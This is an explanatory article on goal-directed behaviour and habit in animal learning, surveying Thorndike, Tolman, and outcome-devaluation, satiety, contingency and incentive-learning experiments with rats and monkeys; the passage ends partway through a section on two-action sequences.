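# Goal-directed behaviour in animals: how devaluation and contingency experiments test whether an animal represents an outcome

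## Two explanations of a learned action

In the study of animal learning, goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that an animal performs because it expects a particular result and wants that result at the time. A simpler process can also produce useful behaviour, in which a familiar situation triggers a movement that worked there before, without using any information about the result. The two can look alike, and since about 1980 psychologists have tried to separate them by experiment. After an animal has learned an action, they either change how much it wants the result or break the link between action and result, then watch whether the behaviour changes. Most of this work uses rats, but some uses mice, monkeys and several birds, including jays, pigeons, chicks, hens, starlings and crows.

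In the standard example, a hungry rat is in a small chamber with a lever in the wall. When the rat presses the lever, a food pellet drops into a tray and the rat eats it. Over the next sessions, the rat presses more and more often. This behaviour has two possible explanations.

One explanation of why a rat presses a lever that delivers pellets is that the pellets have strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. On this account, the rat needs no information about pellets when it presses. The other explanation is that the rat has learned that pressing produces a pellet, and presses because it wants one.

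Both accounts predict that a trained rat will press a lever, so training alone cannot show which is correct. Their predictions differ if the rat comes to dislike the pellets while it is away from the lever. A rat with only the stamped-in connection should press as before on its return, at least until pressing has led to some bad result. A rat that presses because it expects a pellet should immediately press less.

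### Thorndike's habit and Tolman's expectation

The stamping-in account comes from the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, who built the first general theory of how animals learn actions from their consequences. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2008) describes how he shut cats in "puzzle boxes" with food in view outside. A cat could get out by working a device such as a lever or a string. At first it clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it happened on the right movement. Over repeated trials it gradually stopped making the useless movements and escaped faster. Thorndike concluded that the cat never understood the relation between its action and the door opening, and only came to repeat the successful movement whenever it was in the box.

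Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, proposed the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become "more firmly connected with the situation", and those closely followed by discomfort become less so. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than by feeling, as a state of affairs that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach and keep. He also expected learning to depend on how soon the satisfaction came. He imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns a button, and predicted that the cat would learn quickest with the one-second delay and almost certainly never learn with the five-hundred-second delay.

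In this theory, the cat learns a connection between the situation and the movement. The escape and the food strengthen that connection but are not part of what the cat learns.

Many people accepted that the idea of an act, or of its result, tends by itself to produce the act. Thorndike rejected this rival view for humans as well as cats. He held that the law of effect and a companion law of exercise (repetition also strengthens a connection) account for all learning.

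Edward Tolman, another American psychologist, defended a version of the view that Thorndike rejected. In a 1932 book, he proposed that animals act for a purpose and that an expectation of the outcome drives the action. In one experiment from Tolman's laboratory, described by Blaisdell, rats found bran mash, a food they liked, at the end of a maze on each of nine trials. On the tenth trial they found sunflower seed, which they liked less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than on any earlier trial. The natural interpretation is that they had been running towards bran mash and no longer expected it.

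A better-known experiment, which Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, went in the other direction. Three groups of rats ran a maze full of dead ends, and the experimenters counted how many each rat entered. One group found food in the goal box from the start, and its errors fell steadily. Another never found any. The third found food only from the eleventh trial onwards, and its errors dropped sharply on the twelfth. These rats had evidently learned the route without food to reinforce it, and had made little use of that knowledge until there was food in the goal box.

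Blaisdell explains why neither result is decisive. The rats met the changed food in the maze itself, so it could have quickly altered the connection between maze and movement in the way Thorndike described. Tolman and Gleitman's 1949 study is less open to this objection, although Blaisdell groups it with the others. Their rats learned that both arms of a T-shaped maze led to food, one in a dark box and the other in a lit one. The experimenters then gave the rats foot shocks in a separate dark room. Back in the maze, the rats avoided the arm with the dark box. No shock had followed a turn into that arm, so it is hard to see how the law of effect could have weakened the turn. The rats seem to have known that the arm led to a dark box.

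Scholars disagree about how far Tolman had moved from behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour by stimulus and response and avoided talk of mental states. Blaisdell presents Tolman as using the behaviourists' own strict methods to bring cognitive processes back into psychology. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that interpreting Tolman's 1948 paper through later psychology badly distorts its meaning. The dispute is about how to read Tolman and does not affect the maze results.

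### Why a purposeful look settles nothing

A rat that presses a lever and then hurries to the tray looks as if it is pressing to get the pellet, but it would look the same if Thorndike were right. *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays* (Clayton, Emery and Dickinson, 2006) illustrates the general point with two old examples, one about wasps and one about people. Both have been slightly embellished in retelling.

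The French naturalist Henri Fabre studied digger wasps, which feed their young on crickets. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance. She goes into the burrow alone, apparently to inspect it, then comes back up and pulls the cricket in. While one wasp was below, Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away. The wasp came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went down alone again. Fabre repeated this forty times, and the wasp never took the cricket straight in.

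Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often told this story to show that insects are automata. Keijzer (2013) traced its history in *The Sphex story* and found that the results were mixed from the beginning. Fabre himself saw wasps in another colony of the same species give up the extra visit after a few repetitions and pull the cricket in. George and Elizabeth Peckham moved one wasp's grasshopper away four times, and the fifth time she dragged it down without stopping. In the largest test that Keijzer describes, from 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten broke out of the loop sooner, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition had a practical use, because prey that a wasp pulls in backwards can easily stick in the burrow.

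So the wasps are a poor example of pure rigidity. They still illustrate the narrower point, since stocking a nest looks like foresight whether or not a wasp repeats herself. Breaking the loop doesn't prove foresight either. A wasp might skip the visit because she expects the cricket to be gone when she comes up, or only because a response she has just made many times has weakened.

Clayton and colleagues treat the wasp's routine as innate, but learned behaviour raises the same difficulty. Their example is a man who goes upstairs to change for dinner and ends up in his nightgown and in bed. They say this happened to William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, but in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) James told it of "very absent-minded persons". His own slip happened in Paris. Returning after ten years, he walked deep in thought from the street of his old school and found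 himself on the staircase of a house many streets away, where he had lived during his earlier stay. James's explanation for such slips resembles Thorndike's. In a practised sequence, the sensation from each movement triggers the next movement, so one familiar first step can start the whole chain.

Someone watching from the bedroom door would have seen a person competently getting ready for bed. The only sign that this was a habit was that the person wanted dinner. People can report what they wanted, but rats can't, so an experimenter has to create a mismatch between what the rat does and what it wants.

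### The terms

The experiments use a small vocabulary.

- An *outcome* is the event that an action produces. When a rat presses a lever and a sugar pellet drops, the pellet is the outcome.
- *Instrumental* learning is learning to do something because of what it brings about. A rat that presses more once pressing yields pellets has learned an instrumental action.
- *Pavlovian* learning is learning that one event signals another. It shows in responses that the signal draws out, whether or not those responses affect anything. A rat runs to the food tray when it hears a tone that comes before food, although the food would arrive anyway.
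- A *habit* is a learned response that a situation triggers without reference to the outcome's current value. A rat goes on pressing for pellets that it would now refuse to eat.
- A *goal-directed action* depends jointly on the animal's knowledge that the action produces the outcome and on how much it wants that outcome now. A rat that has gone off the pellets presses less, before any press has brought it an unwelcome one.
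- In *extinction* the action is still possible but no longer produces the outcome: the lever is there and the feeder is empty. Pressing fades with time. Experimenters use a short session of this kind as a test, because the rat gets no pellets in it and so can learn nothing new about what they are worth.

On these definitions, habits and goal-directed actions are both instrumental. If a rat presses a lever more because pellets follow, the pressing is instrumental whether it comes from a habitual process, a goal-directed one or both. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, applies the word "habitual" to the process behind an action and never to the action itself, because both kinds of process can drive the same press together. This would explain why a rat presses less for a food it has gone off but does not stop.

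A rat might also approach and paw at the lever through Pavlovian learning, because the lever has come to signal food, much as the rat runs to the tray at the tone. This would look like an attempt to get a pellet, but it would be neither a goal-directed action nor an instrumental habit.

A schedule is the rule by which presses earn pellets. On a *ratio* schedule, the rat earns a pellet after a certain number of presses, such as ten. On an *interval* schedule, the first press after a certain time, such as a minute, earns a pellet, and earlier presses earn nothing. Experimenters often vary the number or the time around an average so that the rat cannot predict the next pellet by counting or timing.

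Ratio and interval schedules differ in how much more food a rat gets by pressing faster. On the ratio schedule, a rat that presses at random moments, on average ten times a minute, gets a pellet every 60 seconds. If it doubles its rate, it gets one every 30. On the interval schedule, a minute has to pass before a press can produce a pellet, and the next press comes about 6 seconds later, so the same rat gets a pellet every 66 seconds. Doubling its rate cuts that only to 63. A rat on a ratio schedule therefore has much more opportunity to notice that pressing faster brings more food.

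### Belief and desire

*The Intentionality of Animal Action*, by the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson (1990), set a standard for explaining what an animal does by its beliefs and desires. Such an explanation needs experimental evidence that the action comes from a belief about what the action does and a desire for the result, and that the two combine rationally. A rat that believes that pressing brings pellets, and wants pellets, has a reason to press, but it would lose that reason if it lost either the belief or the desire. Heyes and Dickinson restated the standard in reply to critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995).

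An action must meet two criteria to count as goal-directed. The belief criterion requires that the behaviour depend on knowledge that the action causes the outcome. The desire criterion requires that the behaviour depend on the outcome's current value to the animal. Blaisdell credits nearly the same pair to several theorists, including Dickinson, as a working definition of goal-directed behaviour, but states it without the words "belief" and "desire".

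Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. The experimenter makes the food less attractive after training, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then tests the action in extinction. Contingency experiments test the belief criterion. Contingency is the chance of a pellet given a press minus the chance of one without a press. An experimenter can reduce it to zero by giving enough free pellets, or below zero by arranging for a press to cancel a pellet that would otherwise have come. An animal that presses because pressing brings food should press less in either case.

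Devaluation alone does not show that an action is goal-directed. A rat might press less after devaluation only because the lever signals a food it now dislikes, which would be a Pavlovian effect. Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, therefore combine the two criteria. Revaluing the outcome tests for desire, and the belief criterion requires that the resulting change in behaviour depend on the relation between action and outcome. An animal could also meet the belief criterion but not the desire criterion. Such an animal would stop pressing once free pellets made pressing pointless, but would keep pressing for pellets it no longer wanted.

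## Rats whose sugar pellets were paired with illness

An early devaluation experiment supported Thorndike's view. In 1980 Christopher Adams, a psychologist at Cambridge, reported on rats that had learned to press a lever for sucrose. After the training, he gave them an aversion to sucrose using injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats feel ill. Rats usually refuse a food if they fell ill soon after eating it, an effect called conditioned taste aversion. Adams then gave the rats the lever again in an extinction test, and they kept pressing as if they had no aversion to the sucrose.

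A rat that had learned only to press in response to the lever would press as much as rats whose pellets had not been paired with illness. But a test may also fail to detect a real difference. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, object on these grounds to the common practice of calling any action a habit if devaluation fails to change it. They point out that an animal might keep working for a devalued food because it is confused, without having a habit.

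A year later, Adams and Anthony Dickinson used a more elaborate design and found that devaluation did reduce pressing.

### Pellets the rats earned and pellets they got free

The experiment had four stages.

1. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet. In the same sessions, a different kind of pellet arrived free, whatever the rats did.
2. With no lever available, the rats ate both kinds of pellet on separate occasions. Some rats got lithium chloride after eating the earned kind, and the others got it after eating the free kind.
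3. The lever came back for an extinction test, with no free pellets either.
4. In a later reacquisition test, pressing produced pellets again.

In the extinction test, rats with an aversion to the earned pellets pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free pellets. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, call this the first report of the effect. No press had ever led to illness or to a pellet that the rat disliked. To press less, a rat apparently had to combine two things it had learned at different times: that pressing brought these pellets and that they were now unpleasant.

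### What each part of the design excludes

Taking the lever away during devaluation ensures that no press comes shortly before the illness. If Adams and Dickinson had injected the rats straight after a session of pressing, the illness would have followed the pressing as well as the pellets. By the law of effect, the rats could then have pressed less without knowing anything about the pellets. Some laboratories also carry out devaluation in a different place. Turner and Balleine fed their rats the pellets in empty cages in a quiet room. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, used separate boxes for the first of five rounds and the training chambers, with the levers retracted, for the other four.

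The test has to be in extinction for a similar reason. If pellets arrived during the test, a rat would press, taste something nasty and press less afterwards, as Thorndike would expect. Turner and Balleine tested the same 20 rats with and without pellets and got different results. The rats had learned to press one lever during one combination of sound and light and another lever during a different combination, both for the same sucrose pellets. On each of three days, ten rats then received lithium chloride after eating the pellets, and the other ten received harmless salt water. By the third day the lithium rats were eating far fewer pellets.

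In extinction, the two groups pressed at similar rates. When pressing earned pellets again, the groups were still level in the opening minutes, before any pellet had arrived, but the lithium rats then pressed much less. An experimenter who ran only the session with pellets would have wrongly concluded that all these rats pressed for the sake of the food, because the lithium rats learned to press less during that session.

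Balleine and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in rats that had to perform two actions in a fixed order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Half the rats had lithium chloride straight after their only session with sucrose, and the other half had it six hours later, too late for a strong aversion. In extinction the two groups performed the opening action of the sequence equally often. Once the sequence earned sucrose again, they started out alike, and then the rats with the aversion quickly gave up both actions. (They had not tasted sucrose between the illness and the extinction test, which turns out to matter.)

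The free pellets control for side effects of the illness. Rats that have been ill several times may move about less, distrust pellets in general, or dislike the chamber where pellets used to appear, and any of these would lower their pressing. Rats with an aversion to the free pellets had the same injections and also learned to dislike a food from that chamber, so their pressing shows how large these side effects are. The further drop in rats with an aversion to the earned pellets must come from something that connected those pellets in particular with the lever. The control does not show what the connection was, and the lever may only have become a better signal for the earned pellets than for the free ones, because earned pellets arrive while a rat is at the lever.

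That comparison is fair only if the rats disliked the two foods equally. If the aversion to the earned pellets had been stronger, its side effects would have been stronger too, and those rats would have pressed less for that reason alone. The reacquisition test, which let the rats work for pellets again, showed that the two aversions were equally strong. This test had to come last because once a press has brought a rat a pellet it dislikes, no later session can show what the rat would have done from memory.

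A reacquisition test matters even more when devaluation seems to have no effect. If rats keep pressing in extinction and then press just as much for real pellets, the aversion probably never took hold, and the extinction result is uninformative. Turner and Balleine could rule this out because their lithium rats pressed less than the other group once pressing earned pellets again.

### Two actions in one rat

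In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla, at the University of Pennsylvania, published a devaluation design that compares two actions within a single animal. Each rat learned one action that earned food pellets and another that earned liquid sucrose. The experimenters then devalued one of the foods and let the rat choose between the actions in extinction. *Instrumental responses become associated with reinforcers that differ in one feature* (Rescorla, 1990) summarises the results: devaluation made a rat less likely to perform the action that had earned the devalued food and did not affect the other action.

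In this design each rat serves as its own control. Illness, hunger, tiredness and dislike of the chamber should affect both actions alike, so they cannot explain why a rat stops one action but continues the other. To choose correctly, the rat must have stored which action brought which food, not just that its actions brought something good. Experimenters also have the lever earn pellets for some rats and sucrose for others, and they devalue pellets for half the rats and sucrose for the other half. Otherwise a general liking for levers, or for sucrose, could produce the result.

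In a current version by Hu and colleagues, one lever earned food pellets and another earned vanilla-flavoured sucrose, with only one lever in the chamber at a time. Over five two-day rounds, every rat received lithium chloride after one food and salt water after the other, and then took an extinction test with both levers. They ran the reacquisition tests on successive days with one lever each, because a disgusting food delivered to the same tray might have put the rats off the other food too. In their first experiment, rats trained on levers that rarely paid out pressed less for the devalued food, but rats trained on levers that often paid out did not. The result therefore depends on how often the lever paid out in training, and also on the amount of training.

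Experiments with the two-action design also suggest that rats remember which food an action produced after it stops producing it. Otherwise, an extinction test could erase the knowledge it is meant to detect. *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* (Rescorla, 1996) reviews earlier findings that devaluing a food selectively reduced the action that had earned it, even if the experimenters had first extinguished that action or changed the food it earned. However, devaluation takes several days, so the rats may have lost the knowledge in extinction and recovered it before the test.

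### Filling a rat up on one food

Satiety, like illness, can make a food less attractive. An animal that has just eaten a lot of one food loses its appetite for that food but keeps much of its appetite for others, which psychologists call specific satiety. Murray and Rudebeck (2013), in *The drive to strive*, credit Colwill and Rescorla with turning this into a devaluation method. The experimenter lets the animal eat one of its two training foods freely, then offers it both actions in extinction. A full stomach should make a rat less keen on both foods, so the experimenter looks at whether the rat favours the action that earned the other food.

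Becchi, Burton and colleagues (2026) used a typical protocol in *CRF Receptor Type 1 Modulates the Nigrostriatal Dopamine Projection*, a study of stress and the brain. They trained 62 male rats to press two levers, one for grain pellets and one for a 20 per cent sucrose solution. At first every press earned food, but by the end of training the rats had to press 20 times on average. On the test day each rat spent 45 minutes in a clean box with as much of one food as it wanted. Immediately afterwards it spent ten minutes in the chamber with both levers and no food. The next day it ate its fill of the other food and took the test again.

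After eating one of the two foods, the rats pressed the lever for the other food more. The F statistic for this difference was 73.75, and a value of about 4 would have been significant. Half the rats had been confined in a plastic tube for two hours a day for two weeks, and this stress did not weaken the effect.

Becchi and colleagues then swapped the foods, so that the lever for pellets now earned sucrose and the lever for sucrose earned pellets. After a few more training sessions and another round of satiety tests, most groups followed the new arrangement, but the rats that had gone through both the confinement and a forced swim before each of the new sessions did not. The other groups had evidently replaced one set of lever-food pairings with another, which requires more than learning that pressing levers is generally worthwhile.

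When researchers devalue a food by feeding rats until they are full, they need a separate check that the devaluation worked. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019) offered each rat 15 grams of grain or sucrose pellets for an hour, and the groups ate between 5.5 and 11.3 grams on average. After the ten-minute extinction test, the researchers put the rats back in the feeding cages with 10 grams of each food. The rats ate more of the food they had not been fed before the test, so the satiety had lasted through it. All of these rats had small brain lesions, but in the initial test they still chose the lever for the food they wanted.

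Many laboratories sum up the test in a single number. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* gives the usual formula, in which V is the number of presses on the lever for the food that is still wanted and D the number on the lever for the devalued food:

index = (V − D) / (V + D)

A rat that presses only for the food it wants scores 1, and a rat that divides its presses equally scores 0. A rat that presses 30 times for the food it wants and 10 times for the other scores 0.5. Experimenters usually take a high score as a sign of goal-directed control and a score near zero as a sign of habit, although a confused rat would also score near zero. The protocol lets experimenters adjust the amount of food for individual animals that fail to press in the test.

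Satiety is quick and reversible compared with illness, so an experimenter can devalue each food in turn and test the same rat each time. The rat also tastes the food while its value is falling, which is not always the case with lithium chloride. But the effect wears off, and faster in some behaviours than in others. Parkes, Marchand and colleagues (2016), in *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*, tested rats immediately, two hours or five hours after an hour of free eating in a separate cage. Up to two hours later, the rats ate less of the devalued food and worked less for it. At five hours, they still ate less of it but worked equally for both foods.

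An experimenter who tested these rats only at five hours might have concluded that they were acting out of habit. Yet when other rats ate their fill in the training chamber, they still worked less for the devalued food five hours later. Parkes and colleagues suggest that after a long delay, a rat may need cues from the place where it ate its fill before the food's current value can affect its actions. A rat that fails the test may therefore know what the lever produces but have an outdated idea of how much it wants that food.

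### Bitter water and sour water

Food pellets and liquid sucrose differ in taste, texture and smell, and a rat chews one and licks the other. Rescorla's 1990 experiments tested how small the difference between two outcomes could be before rats stopped keeping track of it. He made 16 rats thirsty and trained them to press a lever and pull a chain for water. For the last four days of training, the water from one action contained a trace of bitter quinine and the water from the other a trace of sour hydrochloric acid.

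The flavours did not visibly change the rats' behaviour. They had responded 9.7 times a minute for plain water, and they responded between 9.2 and 10.0 times a minute for the flavoured drinks, at similar rates for both. On Thorndike's account, a reward's effect depends only on how satisfying it is, so two equally satisfying drinks should strengthen the two actions equally and leave the rat with no record of which action produced which drink.

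Rescorla then removed the lever and chain and paired one of the flavours with lithium chloride over three two-day rounds. By the last round, every rat drank all of the safe water and refused the other after the first lick. In a ten-minute extinction test, the action that had earned the poisoned flavour made up 34 per cent of responses, down from 50 per cent at the end of training. The change was clear when each rat was compared with its own earlier behaviour, but a plain comparison of response rates just missed statistical significance because some rats had favoured the lever and others the chain from the start.

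So the rats had registered a detail that their earlier behaviour had not shown. The effect was smaller than with pellets and sucrose. Rescorla suggested that this was because both outcomes were mostly water, and a rat that comes to dislike bitter water may also like water in general slightly less.

Another experiment tried to raise the value of a flavour. Sixteen rats earned sour water with one action and bitter water with the other, and then drank one of these flavours mixed with sugar and the other without. In four days of extinction tests, they showed no preference at first, but by the last two days they more often chose the action that had earned the flavour later mixed with sugar. Rescorla advised caution because he could not check separately that the rats had come to like that flavour more. Drinking either flavour without sugar might have made the rats less inclined to work for it,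 and the sugar might have prevented this. Even then, the rats must have known which action earned which flavour.

The last experiment left the value of every outcome unchanged. Rats learned to poke their noses into a hole for flavoured water, and a noise or a light signalled which flavour a poke would earn. Separately, they learned to press a lever for one flavour and pull a chain for the other. Rescorla then switched on the noise or the light while both the lever and the chain were available and neither produced water. Each signal increased both actions, but towards the end of the test it had a larger effect on the action that had earned the same flavour. The signals had never accompanied the lever or the chain in training, so only the shared flavour could have linked a signal to an action.

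This method, which psychologists call transfer, shows that an animal knows about an outcome but not that it wants it, so a rat could pass a transfer test without meeting the desire criterion for goal-directed action. Rescorla cites earlier work with Colwill in which a signal kept increasing an action associated with the same food even after the experimenters had devalued that food, as long as the action was also associated with a food the rat still valued.

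### Monkeys choosing between objects

Pressing a lever and pulling a chain are different actions, but they also involve different objects. A rat that avoids the chain after developing an aversion to sucrose may know that pulling it brings sucrose, or may only associate the chain with sucrose. Experimenters later addressed this by training rats to move a single object in two directions. This ambiguity is greater in the standard devaluation test for macaque monkeys.

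In the test Murray and Rudebeck describe, a monkey first learns 60 problems, each with one pair of objects and food always under the same one. Half of the rewarded objects cover one kind of food and half cover another. Once the monkey has learned to pick the rewarded object in every pair, the experimenter pairs the rewarded objects with each other, so every choice is between the two foods. The monkey makes these choices on ordinary days and after eating its fill of one food.

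In *Macaque parvocellular mediodorsal thalamus*, the experimenters used peanuts and M&Ms as the foods and arranged the 60 rewarded objects into 30 new pairs. They left the monkey alone with a box of one food for 15 minutes, refilled the box if it emptied, and removed it only after the monkey had taken nothing for five minutes. Control monkeys in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* ate an average of 122 grams in about 28 minutes.

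The score is the number of choices that shift away from a food once the monkey is full of it, summed over both foods. The maximum is 30. A monkey that normally chose each food 15 times, but only four times after filling up on it, would score 22. Three control monkeys in *Dorsolateral prefrontal lesions do not impair tests of scene learning and decision-making* averaged 21.83.

Unlike the rats, the monkeys receive food during the test. Murray and Rudebeck argue that this does not compromise the results, because each trial presents a new pair of objects. A monkey that finds a peanut under one object cannot infer what lies under the next, so it has to remember that from training. Murray and Rudebeck add that monkeys whose brain lesions impair performance do not improve from one test session to the next, although they should if they were learning from the food.

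A successful monkey therefore knows which food goes with which object, and prefers the objects that go with the food it wants. It need not know what its own action does, because it pushes an object aside in the same way for both foods, and the food is already under the object before the monkey moves. Being drawn to objects that go with a wanted food would be enough, and that is closer to a Pavlovian response than to a goal-directed action. Murray and Rudebeck accordingly call this object–outcome knowledge.

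Rhodes and Murray tested action–outcome knowledge in monkeys with a task in which the only choice was between two movements. A monkey could either tap a touch-sensitive screen six times within two seconds or hold a hand on it for two seconds. Tapping earned one food and holding earned another. After eating its fill of one food, the monkey chose between the movements in extinction, when neither earned food. Monkeys without lesions made significantly more of the movement that had earned the food they had not just eaten. Because both movements used the same screen, the monkeys could not have been choosing based on an attraction to one object over another.

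Damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, disrupted the effect in both tasks. Monkeys with this damage still learned at a normal speed which objects hid food, and on ordinary days they still chose according to their usual tastes. They had trouble only when the value of a food changed. Murray and Rudebeck report an experiment by Wellman and colleagues on when the amygdala is needed in the object task. Temporarily switching off part of it while a monkey was filling up on a food disrupted the monkey's later choices, but switching it off afterwards did not. The amygdala therefore seems necessary for registering that a food has lost its appeal. Both tasks require this, so the shared effect of the damage does not show that monkeys store knowledge about objects and knowledge about actions in the same way.

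## Rats that had to taste the food again

A devaluation test works only if the animal's desire for the food has changed by the time of the test. In most of the experiments described so far, the animals had tasted the food as it lost its appeal. Rats and monkeys that filled up on one food tasted it throughout, and rats that went through several rounds of lithium chloride tasted the pellets again after the first illness. These experiments therefore could not show whether a rat wants a food less as soon as it has fallen ill or lost its appetite, or only after it tastes the food again.

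### Hungry rats made thirsty

*Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) describes experiments from 1988 and 1989 by Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. For some, the lever earned sucrose solution and the chain earned food pellets, and for others the reverse. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and counted lever presses in extinction.

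A sugary drink suits a thirsty rat better than dry pellets do. If the rats knew what the lever produced, and if thirst alone determined how much they wanted it, thirsty rats that had pressed for sucrose should have pressed more than those that had pressed for pellets. They did, but only if they had already consumed both foods while thirsty. Without that experience, it made no difference which food they had pressed for, even though they had drunk plenty of sucrose in training when they were not thirsty.

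Dickinson and Dawson called the missing step incentive learning. An animal learns an outcome's incentive value, which is how much it currently wants the outcome, by consuming it in a particular state, such as thirst. Tolman had argued for something similar in 1949. The opposing view, which Clark Hull had made standard in the 1940s, was that hunger and thirst drive learned behaviour directly, so a thirstier rat works harder.

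Lopez and colleagues tested the two views by changing only how thirsty the rats were. For six days, 32 rats alternated between days with free water and days when they had gone 22.5 hours without it. Half drank a flavoured solution on the thirsty days, and the other half drank it on the days with free water. All the rats then learned to press a lever for that solution while thirsty. Before the extinction test, the experimenters let half of each group drink as much water as they wanted. The table shows how much each group of eight pressed in the test, as a percentage of its presses in the last training session.

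| When the rats had first drunk the solution | Thirsty at the test | Not thirsty at the test |
|---|---|---|
| While thirsty | 53% | 107% |
| While not thirsty | 66% | 40% |

On Hull's view, both groups in the right-hand column should have pressed less than the thirsty rats. Only the rats that had already drunk the solution when they weren't thirsty pressed less, and they differed significantly from the other three groups combined. The other group in that column, at 107 per cent, did not differ reliably from the thirsty rats, so its figure is not good evidence that water made those rats keener.

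When pressing earned the solution again, both groups that had drunk their fill of water pressed less, relative to their training, than the thirsty groups. The solution was therefore worth less to the rats that were not thirsty, but those that had never drunk it in that state did not act on the change until they tasted it.

The rats might still have responded to the lever only as part of a place where the solution used to arrive. To test this, Lopez and colleagues had each rat drink one solution while thirsty and a different one while not thirsty. The rats then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for one solution and pull a chain for the other. Twelve of the 36 rats never learned to pull the chain, which left 24. These rats were given free water and then chose between the two actions in extinction. They less often performed the action that had earned the solution they had drunk when not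 thirsty. The chamber had been paired equally with both solutions, so the rats must have connected each solution's value with the action that earned it, or at least with the lever or chain.

The same rule holds when an animal's need increases. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats that were not thirsty and then made some of them thirsty. The thirsty rats pressed more in extinction only if they had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. Once pressing earned the solution again, thirsty rats pressed much more than the others, with or without that experience. Balleine had found the same pattern for both increases and decreases in hunger. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports a similar effect in mice that drank sucrose when they were hungrier than they had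 been in training.

The same effect occurs with outcomes other than food and drink. Lopez and colleagues mention a 1979 study by Hendersen and Graham, whose rats learned to avoid a heat lamp in a hot room. In a cold room, where the heat would have been welcome, the rats kept avoiding the lamp unless they had previously felt its heat in the cold.

It is less clear what a rat learns from tasting the food. Lopez and colleagues favour the idea that the rat notices how pleasant the food is and stores that as the food's value while the rat is that hungry or thirsty. Hungry rats do show stronger signs of enjoyment, such as the mouth movements that go with eating, when they taste a nutritious solution. When Lopez and colleagues wrote, there was no direct evidence that thirst has the same effect.

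### One illness and no second taste

Bernard Balleine and Dickinson then asked whether illness works in the same way as thirst. There are two accounts of how lithium chloride puts a rat off sucrose. In the first, sucrose becomes a signal for illness, so a rat that knows pressing brings sucrose has enough information to stop pressing. In the second, which goes back to the psychologist John Garcia, falling ill leaves a hidden link between sucrose and sickness. The rat values sucrose less only after tasting it again and finding it disgusting.

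Dickinson's own experience illustrates the second account. He ate watermelon for the first time, drank red wine soon afterwards and became mildly ill. The next day he was thirsty and walked back to the melon stall. He lost his appetite at the sight of the slices, and when he took a bite he found that he disliked watermelon. If the melon had already become a signal for illness in his mind, he would have had no reason to walk back.

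The accounts differ about a rat that has fallen ill once and hasn't tasted sucrose since. Balleine and Dickinson published a test of this case in 1991, which Balleine and colleagues summarise. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session. Some received an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards, and others received it after a delay long enough to prevent an aversion. Half of each group then drank sucrose again and the other half drank water, before an extinction test with the lever.

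Pressing fell only in the rats that had fallen ill straight after the sucrose and had then tasted it again. Illness without another taste did not reduce pressing, although under the signal account it should have. Another taste did not reduce pressing in rats without the aversion, so merely drinking sucrose away from the lever did not cause the drop. Later experiments in the same laboratory gave the same result.

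### Rescorla's contrary result

Robert Rescorla, whose two-action design had become a standard devaluation test, disagreed. In 1992 and 1994 he published experiments in which hungry rats earned pellets with one action and sucrose with another, using a lever and a chain. One of the foods was then paired with illness once, and the rats did not taste it again. In extinction, the action that had earned that food was still the one they performed less often.

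The strength of the illness might explain some disagreements of this kind. *Lithium-induced outcome devaluation in instrumental conditioning* compared lithium chloride doses of 3.0 and 1.5 milliequivalents per kilogram of body weight. Only the higher dose reduced the rats' pressing in extinction. The concentration of the injection made no difference, which is evidence against the idea that a strong solution puts rats off the food simply because it hurts more. But a weak dose cannot explain the Cambridge results. The injections that Balleine and colleagues describe in their later experiments were equivalent to the higher dose, and some actions still did not change until the rats had tasted the sucrose again.

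Balleine and colleagues looked instead at the chambers. In the Cambridge chambers, a rat had to press the lever and then push open a panel to reach the tray where the sucrose arrived. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so a rat went straight to the food after pressing the lever or pulling the chain. After illness, the Cambridge rats had pushed the panel less often even if they had not tasted the sucrose again, but they had pressed the lever less often only if they had. In a 1995 experiment, Balleine and three colleagues removed the panel, and a change in hunger then affected lever pressing directly.

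### Two actions in a fixed order

If an action's distance from the food is what matters, this should hold for any two actions that rats have to perform in order. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats on such a sequence, with the panel fixed open. Half the rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half had to do the reverse. After 15 sessions in which the sequence earned water, they had one half-hour session in which it earned sucrose. The rats had learned the order by then, because they were most likely to perform the final action within two seconds of the opening one, but performing the final action did not make the opening one more likely.

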